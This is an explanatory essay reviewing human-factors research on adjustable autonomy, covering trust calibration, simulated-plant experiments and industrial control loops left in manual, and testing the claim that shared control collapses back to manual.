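# Why adjustable autonomy collapses back into manual control, and when it does not

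## Adjustable autonomy and the ways it can fail

Adjustable autonomy is an arrangement in which the division of control between a person and a machine can change while the machine is in use. A camera with a mode dial is an everyday example. In manual mode, the photographer chooses both the aperture and the shutter speed. In aperture priority mode, the photographer chooses the aperture and the camera sets a shutter speed to match. In fully automatic mode, the camera sets both. The maker leaves the choice of mode to the photographer because no single mode suits every picture. Automatic exposure, for example, copes well with a street at noon but tends to turn snow grey.

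Engineers have built adjustable autonomy into aircraft, chemical plants, air-defence missiles, cars, insulin pumps and AI agents that write and run software. They hope people will hand over more of a task when the machine is good at it and less when it isn't. A common complaint is that people don't do this, or not for long, and that a photographer, for example, will turn the dial to manual after a few ruined pictures and leave it there. Whether people behave this way is an empirical question. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with technical systems, have studied parts of it for about fifty years, and most of the vocabulary comes from them.

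### Levels of automation

The usual starting point is a list of ten levels of automation, a level being one setting on a scale from fully manual to fully automatic. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, drew it up for remotely controlled vehicles and mechanical arms that work under the sea. Nobody at the time could build a robot to do such work alone, so the practical designs all lay somewhere between a joystick and a robot, and the list was a way of telling them apart. Later writers usually print it in a shortened form, roughly like this:

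| Level | Division of control |
|---|---|
| 1 | The person does everything |
| 2 | The computer offers a full set of options |
| 3 | The computer narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | The computer suggests one option |
| 5 | The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | The computer allows a limited time for a veto, then acts |
| 7 | The computer acts, then always informs the person |
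| 8 | The computer acts, and informs the person if asked |
| 9 | The computer acts, and informs the person if its own rules call for it |
| 10 | The computer decides and acts alone |

Level 1 is manual control, level 10 is full delegation, and the levels in between are partial delegation. Two familiar forms of partial delegation are level 5, where a person approves each action, and level 6, where the machine goes ahead unless a person vetoes the action. Sheridan and Verplank used the term "supervisory control" for cases where a person sets goals for a machine, watches it work and can step in.

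A single autonomy level for a whole system hides differences between its functions. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) split a task into four functions (gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and carrying out the decision) and gave each its own level. A car's satellite navigation unit, for example, collects traffic data and estimates journey times without the driver's help, so it sits high on the scale for gathering and analysing. It proposes two or three routes and leaves the choice to the driver, which puts it near level 3 for deciding. The driver does all the steering. Separate levels give a dissatisfied user more ways to take back part of the task: a driver who no longer trusts the suggested routes can still use the traffic data. *Designing by Degree*, a recent study of an uncrewed naval vessel,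 showed experts three ways of dividing the work, and they favoured the one that used different levels at different stages of a decision.

Designers had traditionally given each task either to the human or to the machine. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) describes intermediate levels of automation as a way to keep operators involved, so that they would know what was going on and could recover when the automation failed. In the same experiment, however, performance was worse when person and computer generated the options jointly than when either did so alone. In twenty years of studies in realistic simulators, Jamieson and Skraaning found that models based on types and levels of automation predicted performance poorly. The scale is probably best used to describe arrangements, since a system at level 5 won't necessarily be safer than one at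 level 7.

### Who changes the level

Automation is called adaptable when the person changes its level and adaptive when the system does. *Optimizing Adaptive Automation in Aviation* (Vogl, D’Alessandro and colleagues, 2024) illustrates both with a pilot. The pilot turns an adaptable system up or down to suit the weather, the phase of flight or the workload. An adaptive system might take on more of the task when sensors or performance measures indicate that the pilot is overloaded, then hand some back when the workload drops. The paper contrasts both with static automation, such as a conventional autopilot, which the pilot can switch on or off but which does the same share of the work whenever it is on.

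An adaptable system makes the pilot choose the level of automation, which adds to the workload of someone who may already have too much to do. An adaptive system removes that task, but the pilot then has to keep track of whether they or the automation is flying, and a badly signalled change of control can be dangerous.

Laboratory studies provide decent evidence that changeable automation helps. *Teaming With Technology* (Johnson, 2025) pooled 35 studies that compared it with a fixed level of automation or with manual control. Performance improved by about a third of a standard deviation (0.35, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.10 to 0.60), and reported workload fell by about half a standard deviation. Systems that responded to the operator's state gave the largest gains. Systems that stepped in when performance dropped gave the smallest and least consistent gains, partly because some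 operators worried about losing control whenever they slipped. The measurements were mostly taken at the end of a task, so they don't settle the disputed question of whether people would still be using the middle settings a year later. The evidence on skill is even thinner. None of the 35 studies followed it over the long term, and only two tested people on the manual task afterwards, with mixed results.

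### Misuse, disuse and calibrated trust

In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley supplied the standard terms for describing how reliance on automation goes wrong. Use is voluntarily switching automation on or off. Misuse is relying on it too much, so that people stop monitoring it properly or let it bias their decisions. Disuse is neglecting it where it would help. Abuse is when designers and managers automate a function without regard for its effect on the people who have to work with the result. Parasuraman and Riley thought abuse could lead to both misuse and disuse.

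False alarms are a common cause of disuse, and they are hard to avoid when faults are rare. Suppose a detector catches 99% of faults and gives a false alarm on only 1% of the checks where nothing is wrong. If one check in a thousand involves a real fault, a thousand checks will produce about ten false alarms and one true one. An operator who learns to ignore that detector is responding reasonably to experience, but will also ignore the true alarm.

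Both kinds of error also occur outside the laboratory. Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, describes the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its automated navigation system malfunctioned and the crew failed to intervene. It also describes operators in some paper mills who rejected automatic controllers and so lost much of the benefit. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues, 2001) likewise starts from research showing that people both under-use and over-use automated aids. A theory in which people err in only one direction would not account for both findings.

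Lee and See's explanation is based on trust, which they define as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Because trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour, an operator may trust a controller but not use it, for example when there is no time to set it up. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Trust that exceeds those capabilities can lead to misuse, while trust that falls short of them can lead to disuse.

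Calibrating trust is hard because a system's reliability varies. It may be good at one function and poor at another, or good only in calm weather. Lee and See use "specificity" for how closely a person's trust follows these differences. Someone with highly specific trust takes back only the function that failed, while someone who trusts or distrusts the system as a whole has more reason to take back everything. If this is right, a good part of the complaint about the dial depends on how much people can see of what went wrong.

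### Bainbridge's ironies

Even a person with perfectly calibrated trust faces a difficulty that Bainbridge (1983) described in *Ironies of Automation*, writing about process plants and aircraft. Designers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. The rest includes taking over when something has gone wrong, which is usually the hardest part of the job.

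Taking over manual control is also the part of the job for which automation leaves operators least prepared. Manual skill fades without practice, so a once expert operator who has spent years watching screens may make the process oscillate around its target, as a beginner would. Knowledge of the plant fades too. Operators also need to know what the plant is doing at that moment. Bainbridge noted that manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but someone who has to take over in an emergency has no time to do this. She suspected that the automated plants of her day were relying on the skills of former manual operators, and that later generations of staff would not have those skills.

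Monitoring an automated system is no easier than taking over from it. Bainbridge, citing research on vigilance, wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Requiring operators to keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If the computer was installed because it makes better and faster decisions than a person, the person also has no good way to check those decisions as they happen. Ironically, the most reliable systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

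Norman (1989), in *The "Problem" of Automation*, blamed poor feedback instead. He argued that the equipment works well in normal conditions but gives the people in charge too little information, so they are poorly prepared when conditions exceed what it can handle. Bainbridge also pointed out that an automatic controller can hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the fault is beyond control, and she wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. But Norman's account suggests less pessimism, because better displays might fix most of what worried him, while operators who have lost their skills through lack of practice would still need to practice.

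Bainbridge also reported two pieces of weak evidence on whether people take control back. She knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift, or the operators switched the process to manual. She also quoted H. W. Sinaiko's 1972 observation that people let a computer do most of the task assignment when loads were light but overrode it much more often when loads were heavy, although a designer would expect them to want the help most then. The plant is a single anecdote, and Bainbridge linked it to the importance of skill to the operators, without mentioning any failure that might have prompted the switch.

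### The claim and its near neighbours

The claim under test is that when people share control with a machine at a setting between manual and full delegation, a failure or a period of doubt leads them to switch straight to manual and stay there after the cause has gone. Each part of this could be false separately. People might reduce the machine's autonomy by only one level, or they might switch to manual for an afternoon and return to shared control once someone has fixed the fault.

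In the research literature, the closest match to the popular claim that adjustable autonomy collapses back into manual control is a feedback loop described by Lee and See. An operator who distrusts a controller leaves it off and so sees nothing that might restore the trust, while an operator who trusts it slightly more switches it on, watches it work and comes to trust it further. Small initial differences can therefore push people to "either fully automatic or fully manual control", but the popular claim includes only the manual outcome. Lee and See also say that reliance is often graded, and that they treat it as on or off to keep the discussion manageable.

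People use the language of collapse for at least three different outcomes:

- **Return to manual.** One operator moves from a delegated setting to full manual control. The decision may take a second, and the same person can reverse it as quickly.
- **Withdrawal of authority.** An organisation takes permission to act away from the machine, by an order, a policy or a change to the software. The operators may have been content with the old setting, and may have no power to restore it.
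- **Drift to full delegation.** People stop checking and the machine in effect acts alone. Nobody need touch the dial, so the official setting can remain "a person approves each action" long after anyone has read what they are approving.

Drift is the hardest of these failures to detect from records. If users approve nearly every request from an AI agent, the agent may be making good requests or the users may have stopped reading them, and the approval rate alone isn't enough to tell which.

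The best evidence that adjustable autonomy collapses back into manual control would be a case in which people had working intermediate settings, went straight to manual after a failure, and stayed there after someone had repaired the fault and shown them the repair. Evidence against the claim would include people withdrawing only the function that failed, returning to partial delegation as reliability recovers, or responding to trouble by adding a check. Drift to full delegation is also a failure of partial delegation, but it counts against the claim because people hand over more control instead of taking it back.

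Some apparent evidence that adjustable autonomy collapses into manual control should count for less. If a design offers only manual and fully automatic modes, people's return to manual doesn't show that they would have rejected an intermediate setting. Returning to manual is also consistent with calibrated trust when the automation is worse than the person at the task, and the test is then whether the person hands control back once the automation is no longer worse. Investigators write long reports on accidents, but an operator who keeps a controller switched off for ten years may leave no record beyond a setting in a log, so famous cases are a poor guide to how often either happens.

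## Operators of simulated plants

Since the 1980s, researchers have put people in charge of simulated plants, made the automation fail on purpose, and logged when they switched between manual and automatic control. Two series of experiments bear most directly on whether people go back to manual and stay there. Muir, Lee and Moray used a milk pasteurisation plant in which each automatic controller was either on or off, and operators took back control when the automation failed. Sauer and Chavaillaz gave operators up to six levels of automation, and those with six mostly settled on one in the middle.

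### The pasteurisation plant

Jieun Lee (2020) rebuilt the plant for a replication and describes the task in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*. Raw milk flows into a vat, and a pump sends it through a heater. Milk that comes out between 70 and 85 degrees Celsius counts towards the operator's score. Cooler milk goes back to the vat, and hotter milk burns and goes to waste. If the vat runs dry, the plant crashes. In manual mode the operator types in a target pump rate, while in automatic mode the pump matches its rate to the flow of milk into the plant.

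*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) describes one of the original experiments, in which two pumps and a heater each had their own switch between manual and automatic. Participants completed 10 training trials and 50 experimental trials over three days, and rated their trust in the system from 1 to 10 after each trial. On trials 26 and 40, a pump failed to respond accurately. Operators could delegate part of the plant's control by running one pump by hand and leaving the other components on automatic, but no single component had a setting in between.

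In two experiments published in 1996, Muir and Moray varied whether the pump ran at the wrong rate, its display showed the wrong rate, or both. In Jieun Lee's version, each error was either constant, at 10% too high, or random, with a standard deviation of 2%. Including the error-free settings, there were nine combinations. Operators rated their overall trust and made narrower judgements, such as how competent and predictable the pump was and whether it would cope with new conditions. They marked each answer on a 100-millimetre line, with "extremely high" at the right-hand end.

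Muir and Moray found that operators based their trust mainly on how competent the automation seemed. Any sign of incompetence lowered that trust, even an error that had no effect on the plant's output. Trust was closely related to use, with operators using the automation they trusted and preferring to do the job by hand when they distrusted it. This supports the first half of the popular claim and suggests that even a harmless fault can lead operators to return to manual control.

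There is less evidence that people stay in manual control once the trouble has passed. Trust does fall faster than it rises, according to the summary of this research in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*. But in two further simulated-plant experiments, reported by Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan in *The dynamics of trust*, trust fell after faults and recovered during fault-free operation. In the earlier work, according to Jieun Lee's summary, trust began to recover even while a fault continued, though not to its former level. Operators had presumably learned what the fault did and how to work around it.

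Distrust also spread less widely than the popular claim suggests. In Muir and Moray's experiments, it spread from one function of a component to another, but not to an independent component in the same plant. *Guidelines for Trust in Future ATM Systems*, in which the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL reviewed this research, gives the example of a pump with a poor display. Operators came to distrust the pump's control system too, although it was working properly. This overreaction could make someone override good decisions, but an operator who reacts this way takes back control of only the pump.

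### Trust minus self-confidence

Trust can't fully explain the choice between manual and automatic control, because people also differ in how well they think they can do the job themselves. An operator may trust a controller and still expect to do better by hand, or distrust it but be afraid to take over.

John Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, tested this idea in four experiments on the pasteurisation plant. His model combined trust, self-confidence and a bias particular to each operator. It accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variance in the use of the plant's three automatic controllers. In simplified form, the model is:

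*Uₜ = φUₜ₋₁ + A(Tₜ − Sₜ) + B + eₜ*

- *Uₜ* is the share of trial *t* for which the operator uses automatic control, and *Uₜ₋₁* is the share in the previous trial.
- *φ* is inertia. At zero, the operator chooses afresh on each trial, and the closer it gets to one, the more the last choice carries over.
- *Tₜ − Sₜ* is trust in the controller minus self-confidence in manual control, and *A* is how strongly the operator responds to the difference.
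- *B* is the operator's standing bias towards automatic or manual control.
- *eₜ* is whatever the other terms leave unexplained.

As an invented example, suppose *φ* is 0.5, *A* is 10 percentage points and *B* is 25 percentage points. An operator who rates trust at 8 and self-confidence at 6 settles at 90% automatic control. If a fault then cuts trust to 4, use of automatic control falls to 50% on the next trial, then 30%, then 20%, and levels off at 10%. If trust goes back to 8, use climbs to 50%, 70% and 80% on its way back to 90%. If trust recovers only to 7, use settles at 70%.

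Under the equation, operators can move a long way towards manual control after a failure, but they return to automatic control if their trust recovers. According to EUROCONTROL's review, only the one or two most recent experiences affect trust once a session is under way, so recovery should be fairly quick. But an operator who has gone fully manual has no new experiences of the controller and can get stuck, as Lee and See described. Operators who keep the controller running on some trials, or who watch it work on another component, are less likely to get stuck.

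The high percentages of variance explained may overstate the role of trust. The model includes past choices and personal bias, so it can easily predict someone who never touches the heater's switch without any measure of trust. The operators also gave their ratings after each trial, so those who had just used manual control may have adjusted their trust ratings to match. Even so, a later dissertation, *The influence of trust, self-confidence and task difficulty on automation use*, describes a small body of research with similar findings. When people can turn automation on and off, their choice seems to depend on a combination of trust and self-confidence, and not on the automation's accuracy or the task's difficulty.

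In John Lee's fourth experiment, operators monitored automation more often when they distrusted it. Muir and Moray found the same relationship. Closer monitoring lets operators keep using a controller they doubt, but the effort of checking can also become a reason to stop sharing control with it.

### A bias towards staying in manual

According to EUROCONTROL's review, faults in the system reduce operators' trust in it, while accidents under their own control reduce their self-confidence. An operator who is struggling with manual control should therefore become more willing to switch to automatic.

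*Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process* (Lee and Moray, 1992) examined operators' behavior before severe accidents in a simulated plant. Operators rightly switched to manual control when a fault made automatic control impossible, but very few switched to automatic when a disturbance interfered with manual control. They continued by hand even when this led to a catastrophic failure. Engaging the automation took the same number of keystrokes as giving a manual command, so convenience can't explain the difference.

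Of the laboratory results, this one best supports the idea that people tend to stay in manual control. It also resembles Sinaiko's observation, quoted by Bainbridge, that people override a computer more when they are busiest. But these operators were already in manual and struggling to control the plant. Handing over would have meant leaving a half-solved problem to a controller that might not cope either. The result doesn't show whether the same operators would have stayed in manual in calm conditions, after someone had fixed the automation. The choice of episodes could also exaggerate the bias toward manual control, since operators who handed over in time may have avoided the kind of accident being studied.

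### Two replications

Jieun Lee's two replications of Muir and Moray's work suggest that the preference for manual control depended partly on who the original operators were. The first, also reported in *Revisiting human-machine trust* (Lee, Yamani and colleagues, 2021), followed the original procedure with a newly programmed plant. The second used only engineering students, to match the original group more closely, and shortened the sessions.

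| | Muir and Moray | First replication | Second replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators | 6 male engineering students | 12 male students | 12 engineering students, 6 of them women |
| Bonus for performance | Yes | No | No |
| Time in automatic pump mode | 11.67% | 63.87% | 26.86% |
| Average score (share of milk pasteurised) | 97.3% | 93.58% | 87.45% |

Jieun Lee suggests that people in 2018 were more used to automation than people in the 1980s, and that the difficulty of the manual task may have undermined the students' self-confidence. The familiarity explanation looks incomplete, because the engineering students in the second replication used automatic control less than half as much as the students in the first. The bonus might also matter, since it gave the original operators a reason to work at their manual skills. The original experiment had only six people, so the habits of two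 or three could account for much of the gap.

The operators also differed in ways the averages don't show. In the first replication, three ran the pump entirely by hand and another three ran it entirely on automatic. In the second, with an accurate pump and an accurate display, the mean time in automatic was 30%, with a standard deviation of 48.3 percentage points. Three people at 100% and seven at zero would produce exactly these figures. This looks a lot like the split towards fully automatic or fully manual control that Lee and See predicted, in a task where each operator had one pump with one switch.

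Faults hardly changed how operators divided their time between automatic and manual control. In the first replication, they spent 64.4% of their time in automatic when both pump and display were accurate, and 64.0% when both had random errors. The one exception was a run with constant errors in both, where the share fell to about 43%. The errors were small, and some operators couldn't identify them, so an obvious failure might have had more effect.

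Trust predicted behaviour less well than in the original work. Its correlation with time in automatic was 0.31 in the first replication and 0.09 in the second, which was not statistically significant. The second replication also measured self-confidence. Operators spent 31% of their time in automatic when their trust exceeded their self-confidence, and 25% when the reverse was true. The difference is in the direction the model predicts, but it is small and comes from only ten people, each measured nine times.

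Early in the training sessions of the second replication, all the students preferred the automatic pump. Their self-confidence grew with practice, and by the experimental sessions 6 of 11 were running the pump by hand. They returned to manual control because they had learned to do the job, and no breakdown prompted the change. Some students who tried manual control at the start of the experimental sessions failed repeatedly and went back to automatic, which the 1992 operators had been very reluctant to do.

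### Up to six levels

Each controller in the pasteurisation plant was either on or off, so the results there do not show whether a dissatisfied operator would have accepted a little less automation. Sauer and Chavaillaz's experiments offered intermediate levels. *How operators make use of wide-choice adaptable automation* (2017) combines the data from five of them, with 154 participants running a computer simulation of a complex work environment. About 95% of participants had a clearly preferred level, which they used more than half of the time. They strongly preferred intermediate levels to those near either end of the scale. Most switched rarely, and usually to a nearby level.

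This is hard to reconcile with a general pull towards manual control. Such a pull would have made people drift away from the intermediate levels, and the usual switch would have been large. A well-calibrated person would also make only a small switch after a small disappointment.

Another experiment with six levels tested the effect of unreliable automation. Forty people trained for three hours on a process control simulation, with automation that was either fully reliable or right half the time. They then worked for two and a half hours with automation that was either 100% or 60% reliable. Most did not switch levels often. They usually chose a level that relieved them of most tasks but left the decisions to them, something like having the computer propose an action and wait for approval. Bad experience in training had no strong effect on later performance or complacency.

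People who had trained with automation that failed 50% of the time did not give up on it, even though that failure rate is far worse than two pump faults in fifty trials. One reason may be that low reliability also reduced their self-confidence. If John Lee's model is right, a fall in self-confidence makes people rely on automation more and a fall in trust makes them rely on it less, so the two effects could roughly cancel out. The experiment also found complacency among people with highly reliable automation. For them the greater risk was gradually delegating everything while the official autonomy level stayed the same.

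The preferred level of automation varied a good deal from person to person. In *Calibrating Adaptable Automation to Individuals*, Thropp, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2018) examined one possible reason, attentional control, which is the ability to focus attention and shift it between tasks. They asked 303 undergraduates how much computer assistance they would want in a detection task if the computer were right 90% of the time. Students who scored low on attentional control wanted 67.5% on average, and those who scored high wanted 61.5%, with individual answers among the high scorers ranging from zero to 88%. Someone who wanted no help from the start will look like a case of collapse into manual control to anyone who sees only the final setting. Parasuraman and Riley had already warned that large individual differences make the use of automation difficult to predict.

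### Fixed and changeable levels compared

People may like choosing a level of help without being good at it. Thropp and colleagues later had 36 students watch lines flash on a screen and listen to tones, and pick out the briefer ones. The students could choose from four levels of help. At the highest level, the computer classified each signal and the student had three seconds to veto its answer. Performance was better in a second experiment, in which the researchers assigned the level. They concluded that the amount of control people want does not necessarily match the amount they need.

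At Idaho National Laboratory, a US nuclear research centre, Le Blanc, Spielman and colleagues (2015) compared four ways of dividing control of a simulated chemical plant between an operator and a computer (*Enabling Situation Awareness Under High Levels of Automation*). The plant had seven quantities to keep within range, such as tank levels and concentrations. In the manual arrangement, the operator ran everything. In the intermediate one, the computer proposed a fix when a quantity was about to go out of range, and the operator confirmed or dismissed it. In the adaptable one, the operator could hand over any of four groups of tasks to the computer, with some restrictions on the order. In the automatic one, the computer ran everything unless the operator overrode it.

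In a first experiment, 101 psychology students each spent an hour on the task, and the results showed no difference between the intermediate and adaptable arrangements. Many of the students lost control of the plant and never regained it. For the second experiment, the researchers trained 16 laboratory employees until they could run the plant by hand for ten minutes without a shutdown. Each employee then used all four arrangements, for a total of about ten hours including training. The table gives the average time that any quantity was out of range during a one-minute period.

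| Arrangement | Before a change in customer demand | After the change | After a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 5.9 seconds | 8.0 seconds | 5.8 seconds |
| Intermediate | 1.8 seconds | 6.7 seconds | 7.0 seconds |
| Adaptable | 0.8 seconds | 2.2 seconds | 11.9 seconds |
| Automatic | 0.2 seconds | 1.0 seconds | 16.7 seconds |

Automation helped in normal running but hurt after a fault. The faults were either an automation failure or a pump that lost flow without explicit warning, and operators who were already working by hand coped with them best. With the adaptable arrangement, performance was closer to automatic than to manual control, both in normal running and after a fault, probably because the operators had handed much of the plant over to automation. Letting them choose the level therefore did not avoid automation's drawbacks after a fault. They still liked the adaptable arrangement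 and rated it the most stable and least complex of the four.

Given these figures, a return to manual control seems more reasonable than the word "collapse" suggests. An operator who expects another fault soon has good reason to use manual control for a while. Once faults become rare again, staying in manual means several more seconds out of range in an ordinary minute and a higher workload. The operators may not notice this loss, since they reported no significant differences in their own performance between the four arrangements.

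The Idaho operators made any changes of level themselves. *Maybe adaptive (not adaptable) automation in production* (Berretta, Tausch and Glogowski, 2025) tested whether a system would do this better. In the study, 27 participants assembled a gearbox with a robot. In one group the robot adjusted its speed to how close the person was, in another the participants set the speed with buttons, and in a third the speed was fixed. The group with the self-adjusting robot had the fastest production times and reported more absorption in the task. The group with buttons reported more autonomy, but also greater demands. Both groups had a better experience of the collaboration than the fixed-speed group.

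Berretta and colleagues did not think the results consistently favoured either form of control, and the groups were so small that the experiment could easily have missed real differences. Trust in the robot rose in all the groups over the four trials, and the groups became more alike in how much they trusted it. The experiment used a working robot, so it provides little evidence about who should have authority over the level of autonomy after a failure. The results do fit the concern that choosing the level adds to a person's workload.

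### Why the two programmes differ

The number of levels is probably the most important difference between the pasteurisation plant and Sauer and Chavaillaz's simulations. Suppose an operator's trust in a pump falls from high to moderate. An operator with two settings has to either continue as before or take the pump back completely, while one with six can just move down a level. The same loss of trust would then appear as a return to manual in one simulation and as a minor adjustment in the other. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because neither programme compared two groups facing the same faults in the same plant, one with a simple switch and the other with a range of levels.

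The stakes were low in both programmes, where mistakes lost only some imaginary milk or a few points. Higher stakes might well make people slower to forgive a failure. EUROCONTROL's review cites a 1994 study by Riley in which people took longer to turn automation back on after a failure when the situation was risky. It also quotes a typical comment from interviews with four air traffic controllers about proposed new tools: "The tool would never be trustworthy again if it failed." But the review also reports that controllers had come to accept and rely on a conflict alert known for its nuisance alarms, because they understood its limits and could see its benefits. Controllers' predictions of how they would react to a failure may be a poor guide to how they treat a tool they already use.

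Most of the participants were students who had learned the task within the previous few days. Professionals have more confidence in their manual skills, so John Lee's model implies that they should prefer manual control more strongly at any given level of trust. The student experiments may therefore understate how strongly operators in a real control room prefer manual control. Studies of professionals are starting to test this. The U.S. Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory gave 17 military aviators optional automation that was either 70% or 90% reliable, to compare their stated trust with their use of it. Its researchers still regard that relationship as unclear.

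Exposure was also short: three days in the original pasteurisation experiment, ten hours at Idaho, and five and a half hours in the forty-person study. The finding that people rarely switch therefore comes from hours or days of use. Over an afternoon, rare switching kept most of Sauer and Chavaillaz's participants at a comfortable middle level. But the same inertia could keep a controller in manual for years if someone put it there during a bad week and nobody had a particular reason to change it back.

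## Control loops left in manual in process plants

The experiments on simulated plants lasted hours or days, whereas refineries, chemical plants and paper mills run for years, and their control systems log whether each controller is in automatic or manual. Engineers who count the controllers often find that around a third are not in normal automatic operation. Many of these are in manual for reasons that have little to do with trust, so the figure is weaker evidence than it first seems that people take control back and keep it.

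### Loops and the layer above them

A control loop consists of a sensor, a controller and a valve or other device that acts on the process. Suppose a tank of liquid should stay at 80 degrees. The sensor measures the temperature, and the controller compares it with the target, called the setpoint, and opens or closes a steam valve to reduce the difference. Nearly all controllers use the same formula, PID (proportional-integral-derivative), which is based on how large the difference is, how long it has lasted and how fast it is changing.

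When an operator switches the loop to manual, the controller stops moving the valve, and the valve stays where it is until the operator enters a new position. The temperature still appears on the screen, but if the incoming liquid turns colder, the tank will cool until somebody notices.

Many plants add a model predictive controller, which uses a mathematical model to forecast how the process will respond to possible adjustments. According to MathWorks' *What Is Model Predictive Control?*, the controller calculates the best sequence of adjustments within set limits, makes only the first, and then recalculates with fresh measurements. The adjustments are usually new setpoints for the PID controllers below it.

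Operators can use an intermediate setting between predictive control and manual, in which the predictive controller is off and they choose the setpoints for the PID loops to hold. *Why Are Control Loops Operated in Manual Mode?* (2014), from Control Station, a company that sells loop-monitoring software, describes how staff who doubt a predictive controller's models switch to this setting instead of manual.

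### The Honeywell survey

The largest audit comes from Honeywell, which makes control systems. Desborough and Miller, in *Increasing Customer Value of Industrial Control Performance Monitoring*, reported on about 26,000 PID controllers from a range of industries, using data collected over two years around 2000. They rated 16% excellent, 16% acceptable, 22% fair and 10% poor. They classed the other 36% as open loop, meaning the controller was not correcting the process.

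The 36% figure can be a little misleading as a measure of manual control. A controller counted as open loop if it was in manual, or its output was stuck at a limit, for more than 30% of the data. A controller would therefore count if its valve sat fully open for a third of the time, even if nobody had touched it, or if an operator ran it in manual for a third of the time and in automatic for the rest. Elsewhere in the paper, Desborough and Miller write that operators had removed automatic control from almost 30% of the sampled controllers. Stuck outputs may account for the difference.

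Predictive controllers did no better. As many as 30% were inoperative, and operators had made a similar share ineffective by clamping the controllers' limits. For example, if a controller may set a reactor's temperature anywhere between 340 and 360 degrees, an operator who narrows the range to between 349 and 351 leaves it almost no room to adjust the temperature. The screen still shows the controller as on, but the operator has in effect chosen the temperature.

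Clamping is a hidden return to manual control for the decisions the predictive controller was supposed to make. The PID loops underneath keep working, so the plant drops down a level but is still some way from full manual control. Like drift to full delegation, clamping changes who does the work without changing the official setting, so managers who track only whether a controller is switched on will miss it. In *Making APC Work*, an article on managing advanced process control (which includes predictive control), Dhaliwal warns that a controller can be online and deliver little benefit. If managers reward uptime, operators also have a reason to clamp a controller they dislike instead of turning it off.

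Part of the problem is that predictive controllers are hard to follow. It is easy to see why a PID loop opens a steam valve when a tank is cold, but a predictive controller might cut the steam to a tank that is already cool because it forecasts a pressure problem somewhere else. In *The MPC elucidator*, Guerlain, Jamieson and colleagues (2002) found that operators' displays, which were tables of numbers spread over several pages, gave poor support for monitoring the controller and diagnosing problems. Desborough and Miller called for better displays, training and diagnostics so that operators wouldn't constrain the controllers so tightly.

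### From the night shift to the day shift

Desborough and Miller describe how a single loop typically ends up in manual. At night the cooling water is colder, so the plant can run at maximum throughput. The night operator changes a controller's gain, which is how strongly it responds to an error, and the loop works better. Nobody tells the day operator, who is trying to save energy. Under daytime conditions, the new gain makes the measured value change too quickly and sets off one alarm after another. The day operator eventually puts the controller in manual. This calms the process but wastes some energy, and the operator has to adjust the loop by hand for the rest of the shift, which distracts from other work.

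The day operator saw a controller misbehaving and had no way of knowing that a colleague had retuned it for different conditions and that nothing in the loop had broken. In John Lee's model, the operator's trust in the controller fell below their confidence in controlling the loop by hand. A line in the shift log about the retuning could have prevented this.

The scenario also suggests why a loop might stay in manual. To find out what happened, the control engineer has to piece together how the plant was running, how well the loop performed, which alarms sounded, what the operators did and who changed the tuning. A typical engineer looks after 200 to 400 controllers, and often nobody examines the basic loops unless an operator reports a problem. An operator who has already solved the problem by switching to manual may see little reason to report it.

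### Distrust, worn valves and loops that belong in manual

Some loops are correctly left in manual. Desborough and Miller give the example of a bypass flow controller that the plant needs only during start-up. Other loops are obsolete, but nobody has removed them from the system. Predictive controllers also tend to be off during start-up and shutdown because they often can't handle very low production rates.

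Faulty equipment explains many of the other loops left in manual. A sticking valve doesn't move until the controller's signal builds up enough force, and then it jumps too far. The controller pushes it back, it sticks again, and the process oscillates. Desborough and Miller attributed about a third of the controllers they rated fair or poor to valve problems. In one case, an environmental team tightened valves to stop hydrocarbon leaks. Weeks later, operators complained of sluggish, oscillating control, and the engineer had a technician loosen the valves.

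In a 2020 troubleshooting guide for the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), Brian Sullivan suggests testing for a sticking valve by putting the loop in manual. If the process settles down, the valve may be at fault. An operator can do the same thing to get through a shift, but it doesn't repair the valve. Sullivan also describes configuration mistakes. A controller set to act in the wrong direction usually becomes unstable within minutes of being switched on. Another wrong setting makes the controller so slow to follow a new setpoint that some operators see this as a reason to stay in manual.

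In all these cases, operators distrust a controller that works badly, so their trust is reasonably well calibrated. Two other observations fit the popular claim better. Nash (2020), in *Aggregated PID data provides process manufacturers with new insights*, writes that operators tend to take over critical or dangerous loops when these run close to a limit, and that they commonly report feeling safer in control. They might take over even when the controller is sound. Dhaliwal has often heard at poorly maintained plants that advanced control "does not work" or that operators can do better, and thinks these opinions are hard to change once they take hold. If so, operators could remain distrustful after the fault is fixed.

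In paper mills, it is hard to separate operators' distrust of automatic controllers from problems with the controllers themselves. Lee and See's example of mill operators who rejected automatic controllers, taken from Zuboff (1988), leaves unclear how well the controllers worked. At a mill described in McKinsey's *The potential of advanced process controls in energy and materials* (2020), most operators had little faith in the advanced controllers and ran the mill by hand. But the mill had never set up several of the controllers properly, and it had never calibrated some critical sensors, which made certain controllers useless.

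The mill's managers had the instruments calibrated, taught operators what the controllers did and held daily meetings about their use. McKinsey reported that throughput had risen 15% after 12 weeks. This is evidence that distrust need not be permanent, but it doesn't show how much trust the calibration, training and meetings restored, because McKinsey sells this kind of advice and the managers also told operators that they expected them to use the controllers.

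Desborough and Miller describe a case at BP's Grangemouth refinery in Scotland, where temperature swings in a reactor kept a predictive controller at its limits and the program that maximised the feed rate could not run safely. Specialists found four badly tuned PID controllers. After these were retuned, a few models updated and some temperature limits changed, the refinery turned the program back on and throughput rose.

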